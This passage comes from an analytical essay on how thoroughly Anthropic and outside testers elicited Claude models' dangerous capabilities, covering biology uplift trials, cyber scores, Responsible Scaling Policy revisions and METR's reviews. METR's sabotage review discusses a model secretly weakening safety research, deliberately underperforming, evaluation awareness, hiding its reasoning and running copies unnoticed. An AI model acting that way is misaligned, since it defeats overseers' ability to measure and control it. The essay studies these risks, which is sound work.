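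The model remained significantly weaker than experts at cloning, protocols and figures, so the tools changed the result for only one skill. LAB-Bench is also a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that the benchmark's protocol questions come from inserting artificial errors into public protocols, and that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

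The British institute did not publish its biology findings, but the joint report contains another useful comparison with Anthropic's results on hacking. In the American team's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the Cybench challenges with ten attempts each. Anthropic later reported 35.9% for the newer Claude 3.7 with the same number of attempts on a slightly different selection. As with RE-Bench, an outside team's score for the older model was close to or above Anthropic's score for its successor. The gap between testers was probably much smaller than on RE-Bench, since the two models also performed fairly similarly in Anthropic's own hacking tests.

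### More help at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported an outside trial by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Ten people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those in the assisted condition could use several companies' models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

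The study's main result is that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's uplift. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 3.4× by Anthropic's method, which is still higher than any result in Anthropic's trials.

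On a set of virology questions, people with AI scored 27.7% and people without it scored 5.1%, an uplift of 5.4×. The ratio was this high partly because the questions were so hard for the control group. It exceeds Anthropic's 5× level, but the score doesn't prove that someone could make a weapon. A 5× uplift was easy to reach on this test but impossible on another, which is a good reason not to apply the same threshold to both.

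Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better without a person. On LAB-Bench, people with AI scored 42%, while the best model on its own scored 61%. On a set of molecular biology questions, the scores were 25% and 49%. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, since 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify its answers. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some participants probably replaced the models' correct answers with their own wrong ones.

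This is direct evidence that novices can under-elicit a model, but it is weak evidence about Claude. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and some of the gap may come from people choosing weaker models. On some tasks, people with AI did better than AI alone. They scored 28% on the short-answer questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

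AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the need to search the literature. This suggests that the choice of background material can matter as much as access to a model.

Anthropic could check whether inexperienced users lower the scores in its own trials by having Claude write a plan alone and grading it with the same rubric. It did something similar for Mythos Preview in a trial on constructing catastrophic scenarios, testing both people with PhDs in biology who used the model and the model running alone in a harness. Neither produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Because the model failed with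 and without people, inexperienced users are a less likely explanation for the result. Anthropic also supplied search and research tools in this trial, though it again used an earlier snapshot of the model.

### Less help in the laboratory

All of these trials tested what people could write or calculate. In 2024 the American institute had suggested testing people in a laboratory instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such trial to date. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

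The available models included Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and models from Google and OpenAI, all without the filters that block dangerous requests. Opus 4.1 became available only in the final week. Participants used harmless materials to carry out five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques, but everyone received four hours of training in using AI, which participants in Anthropic's trials apparently did not get.

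AI did not help people complete the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (68.8%) than without it (55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

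That estimate is lower than the uplift in all of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 trials on weapons plans, including the regraded 1.53× for Claude 3.7. It is slightly higher than the 1.32× that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 in the expert virology trial. The interval includes the 2.53× for Opus 4, so the results are compatible. The study was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% with AI to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

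Poor elicitation may partly explain the disappointing result. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells could have helped a model diagnose a problem. Some people barely used the models. But those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so getting people to use it more would not necessarily have helped. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to do something by hand.

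The study had ties to the companies whose models it tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an organization of major AI developers, helped fund it, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design it. But the funders had no authority over the study, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The models themselves also made mistakes in the cloning task, often supplying wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better software might have prevented some of these errors, since a Python interpreter had made an older Claude much better at sequence questions. But it had not clearly improved that model's cloning, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their results to estimate what people could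 do with models that have additional tools.

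## Whether fuller testing would have changed the safety verdicts

Some of Claude's published scores were too low, but this matters for safety only if a higher score would have led Anthropic to treat the model differently. In an extreme example from another company, Meta tested one of its models on hacking and concluded that it was not dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though it relied on scores that were too low.

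### Results without an explanation

Stein-Perlman gives this example in his June 2025 post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. His main complaint, ahead of elicitation, is that AI companies publish test results, many of them high, and declare their models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

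Anthropic published more than this, including thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had decided the verdict. Stein-Perlman called at least two of the thresholds absurd, including the uplift level that no plan in the trial could have reached. He also objected that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is true, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because a weaker model can still have dangerous capabilities.

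His second complaint is that outsiders can't judge the elicitation because companies keep most of it hidden. He thought the visible parts were sometimes good and sometimes bad, and concluded that models were substantially, and sometimes massively, more capable than their reported results indicated. This goes further than his evidence, because a few bad cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. He described his examples, including the RE-Bench gap between Anthropic and METR, as cherry-picked, and wrote that public information did not allow a systematic analysis.

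The narrower claim about hidden information has other support. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting framework, and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily publish their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds, but that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder. The disclosures would be more useful for judging whether a verdict was right. If Anthropic had named the result that would have made it give Sonnet 4 stronger safeguards, readers could estimate whether better elicitation might have produced it.

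### Do tests overstate what models can do?

When one reader asked Stein-Perlman why any of this mattered, he replied that perhaps it didn't, because he doubted that test results influenced companies' decisions much. This was too pessimistic about Anthropic, which had just activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 partly because of its biology results. Another reader found the argument circular, since someone has to decide what counts as a good test. But a company can say in advance what would change its mind, even if people disagree about the ideal test.

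A third reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate practical ability because they are short and self-contained, while real projects require a model to remember a lot of context for a long time and learn as it works. If so, a model could score very well and still be of little use to an attacker, and under-elicitation would matter much less.

The eight-week laboratory trial supports this view. Novices with AI were no better at completing the core tasks than those without it, even though the models did well on written biology tests. The hacking evidence is less favorable, because the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built a framework that kept track of the operation for Claude, which supplied some of the memory the model lacked. A weakness that a scaffold can make up for is partly a matter of elicitation.

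If tests are easier than real attacks, a high score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. That would be a reason to set thresholds high, but elicitation would still matter for any model that scores below them, because a low score is good evidence of safety only if the testers elicited the model well.

Stein-Perlman also could not understand why Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe, since he thought either both models were dangerous or neither was. The uplift trial partly explains the difference. The average score of people using Opus 4 was 7 percentage points below the 2.8× level, while the average for people using Sonnet 4 was 28 points below it. But Sonnet 4 also scored above the 50% rule-out level on both virology tasks. Anthropic may have had good reasons for giving the trial more weight, but without them Stein-Perlman's objection is still valid.

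Another commenter proposed treating a model as able to help with an attack if it passes a certain ordinary capability benchmark. Companies want high scores on these benchmarks and low scores on dangerous capability tests, so the method would make use of the elicitation they already do for marketing. However, a model can excel at programming but do poorly at virology, so the method would work better for deciding which models need more testing than for reaching a safety verdict.

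### Re-testing from 2023 to 2025

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to using the best elicitation techniques it knew of and to repeating its tests every three months. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest tests three days late and had used the delay to improve elicitation. It wrote in the changelog of its current policy that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

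The October 2024 policy therefore extended the interval to six months, or less if effective compute grew fourfold first. Anthropic used the six-month limit to account for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no better way to estimate their effect. At its informal estimate of a threefold improvement per year, six months of progress would amount to a factor of about 1.7, and a factor of four would take about 15 months. For a model that Anthropic was no longer training, the six-month limit would therefore require a retest sooner than the fourfold limit. Under the longer interval, a verdict based on poor elicitation can stand for twice as long before a full retest.

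Anthropic also acknowledged in its 2024 review that, in one unnamed area of danger, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and thought this posed minimal risk. The margin was the main reason to trust verdicts based on under-elicited scores, so the verdict in that area depended more on judgment than the policy suggested.

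Anthropic also changed its view of which abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. It had originally required them for early signs of autonomous replication, but in October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. It now believed that the abilities it had first described would not need ASL-3 safeguards. If Claude 3 Opus had passed enough autonomy tasks in March 2024 to cross the warning line, Anthropic would have had to pause, only to decide seven months later that the ability did not require those safeguards. In hindsight, under-eliciting Opus on these tasks was probably harmless. However, a company that is free to revise its thresholds as it learns more can also move them for convenience.

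Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, had the most detailed elicitation rules. Anthropic had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve, and had to at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. It also had to leave a safety margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing.

The policy also required informal forecasts of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next full assessment. Anthropic made this kind of estimate for Claude 3 Opus in 2024 but left it out of the elicitation passages for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. It may have made the forecasts privately, since the policy didn't require it to publish them. They would be the most useful numbers for judging its verdicts, because a 2% chance that more work would push Sonnet 4 over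 a threshold would be reassuring in a way that a 30% chance would not.

### Treating Opus 4 as if it had crossed

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic then had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic said there might be a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

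Anthropic would have used the same level of safeguards for Opus 4 even if better testing had proved that the model could help a novice make a weapon, which removed most of the harm that under-elicitation could do at the lower weapons threshold. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, users might have had to put up with stricter safeguards than the model needed. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2, a mistake would have left a dangerous model with too little protection.

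A much higher score on the AI research tests might also have changed little in practice for Opus 4, unless it approached the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress, which required at least ASL-4 security. Under the rule, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 security, and in the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on its sabotage risk that covered much of what the written case would have.

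In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely only on those assessments, it had already promised to write sabotage reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### Risk reports instead of rule-outs

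Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the evidence about its models' abilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. Anthropic promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to share what it found. But the main text sets no standard for elicitation. It drops the earlier requirements for a minimum level of fine-tuning, a comparison with a realistic attacker and a forecast. It also drops the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise.

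Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring these rules. In April 2026 it clarified what it means for AI to double the pace of progress. It then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In July, according to the changelog in version 3.4, it specified that constant or slowing progress would not count as crossing the AI research threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

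A single under-elicited score matters less in a Risk Report than in a rule-out, because Anthropic also has to consider its safeguards and other evidence. But a Risk Report can more easily be wrong without anyone noticing. Under version 2.2, a critic could argue that Anthropic had skipped a required step, such as testing a model without its safety training, whereas under version 3 they can only argue that the evidence is unconvincing.

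An outside review could make up for this, but Anthropic has to arrange one on its own initiative only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information a reasonable safety researcher would need. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and thought it should request one next time. He also found it odd that the report's main risks did not include cyberattacks, where token limits and scaffolds have made the most difference to Claude's scores.

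### METR on the sabotage report

Before these rules existed, Anthropic asked METR to review its 2025 report on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as secretly weakening safety research. One of Anthropic's main arguments was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.

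METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered it plausible that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that runs the model 1,000 times and takes a vote, could make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks an hour or more long. Suppose the model gets the right answer 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and all its wrong answers agree. A majority of 11 attempts would be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost always. If the model were right only 40% of the time, a vote of 1,000 attempts would almost always pick the wrong answer. Voting can therefore make a moderately able model reliable, but it can't help when the model usually makes the same mistake.

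METR did not think this would change the verdict. If one attempt cost $10, the vote would cost $10,000 for a task that a person could finish in an hour. A model secretly sabotaging its developer would also have trouble running 1,000 copies of itself unnoticed. More importantly, METR thought that a model could do hour-long tasks reliably and still fall far short of the general ability needed for dangerous sabotage. METR handled under-elicitation well here by estimating what much better testing might find and then checking whether its conclusion would still hold.

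METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's arguments about models hiding their abilities. Anthropic had written that its efforts to train Opus 4 to be reliable would have made deliberate underperformance very difficult. METR replied that this depended on the training, which Anthropic had not described in enough detail. If the training focused on short tasks, for example, the model could still underperform on long ones. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not affected its tests of the model's behavior. It considered this a significant problem but agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

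The review also shows how much an outsider can learn with better access. METR saw the unredacted report, the stress-testing team's review and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out the stricter autonomy threshold. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally, and that no known ability required tools or methods METR lacked. METR could not publish the answers and could interview only one employee to check them.

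Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Critics who had only the public documents could not have discovered this.

METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about future models' performance and develop ways to establish an upper limit on what those models can do in tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. It expected that ruling out dangerous abilities would require harder and more realistic thresholds.

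### A verdict that later evidence supported

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that survey in detail.

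The most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. This question is about elicitation and covers the same period as the 2024 forecast for Claude 3 Opus. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. In 2024, Anthropic's staff had at least distinguished between 5% and 30%. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

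Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted one person, who had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and so published an updated review alongside the original, as it had done with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

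Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result, although METR found no reason in the summaries it saw to think anyone had felt strong pressure. The wording could also have influenced people, because they read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

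METR doubted that the employees could answer accurately even if Anthropic had worded its questions neutrally. In its experience with trials of AI coding tools, people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. It was especially skeptical that the employees could estimate the upper limit of elicitation for a model they had not used much. Anthropic was using their opinions in place of tests that might under-elicit the model, but the employees might not know what better elicitation could achieve.

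METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out a model that could fully replace researchers. Even without full replacement, progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments, wrote the code and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had found limits in what Opus 4.6 could do, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research.

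The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence. People outside Anthropic had tried the model with far more varied prompts, tools and scaffolds than one company could. Fully automating a field of research would also be hard to miss. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about partial acceleration, which people might not notice, and about groups that keep their work secret.

The survey's three months had also ended by the time METR published its review in May, so the employees' prediction had apparently come true. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. Its verdict on Opus 4.6 was probably right, though METR still considered the published case for that verdict inadequate. If the model had been more capable than the employees thought, public use would have revealed this only after its release.

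### How large a gain would have mattered

Better elicitation could more easily have changed a verdict when the score was close to its threshold. The new rubric reduced Claude 3.7's uplift by more than a quarter without any change to the model, and Sonnet 4's score on the second AI research suite rose by about 10% between two cards. METR's RE-Bench score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.4 times Anthropic's. A verdict that would survive a doubling of the score is therefore much safer than one that would survive only a 10% gain, which is not very secure.

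Sonnet 4's weapons verdict and Opus 4's AI research verdict fall in between, since both scores would have had to rise by about two thirds to change the verdicts. Other evidence makes gains that large unlikely. Sonnet 4 would have had to overtake Opus 4 in the uplift trial, and METR put Opus 4's time horizon at well under two hours.

Opus 4.5 is different because its scores were nearly at the thresholds or already over them. Better elicitation could not make much difference to the verdict, because Anthropic no longer based it on those scores. Whether the verdict was right depends on Anthropic's reasons for discounting the scores, such as the critical failures in the virology protocols and its more subjective assessments of the model's research ability.

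The table shows how much each result would have had to improve to cross its threshold. For Claude 3 Opus and the virology trial with Opus 4.5, the threshold was a warning sign, so crossing it would not have proved that the model was dangerous.

| Verdict | Result and threshold | Gain needed to cross | Consequence of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus below the autonomy warning line | At most 2 of 5 tasks; line at 3 | At least one more task; exact number unpublished | Pause until stronger safeguards or a better test |
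| Claude 3 Opus below the biology warning lines | Less than 25% above Claude 2.1; scores unpublished | Unknown | Same as above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the lower weapons threshold | Plans averaged 50% and 57%; 80% indicated ASL-3 | 30 and 23 points | ASL-3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the autonomy checkpoint | 23% of hard software problems; threshold 50% | 27 points, more than double | More tests and faster preparation for ASL-3 |
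| Claude Sonnet 4 below the lower weapons threshold | Uplift 1.70×; acceptable up to 2.8× | 28 points on the average plan | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4 not ruled out for the lower weapons threshold | Uplift 2.53×; acceptable up to 2.8× | 7 points on the average plan | None, since ASL-3 already applied |
| Claude Opus 4 below the entry-level AI research threshold | 0.355 on the second suite; threshold 0.6 | 0.245, or 69% | Written case on risks; ASL-3 security already applied |
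| Claude Opus 4.5 below the higher weapons threshold | Uplift 1.97× in the virology trial; warning sign at 2× | About 1 point on the average protocol | Closer study; ASL-4 if the model had the dangerous ability |
| Claude Opus 4.5 below the entry-level AI research threshold | 0.604 on the second suite; threshold 0.6 | None; already over | Written case on risks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 below the entry-level AI research threshold | 15 of 16 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up | Unknown; answers could mean anything from 0% to 50% | Written case on risks, which Anthropic had already promised |
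| Claude 4 and 4.5 models without catastrophic hacking ability | No formal threshold | Undefined | Undefined |
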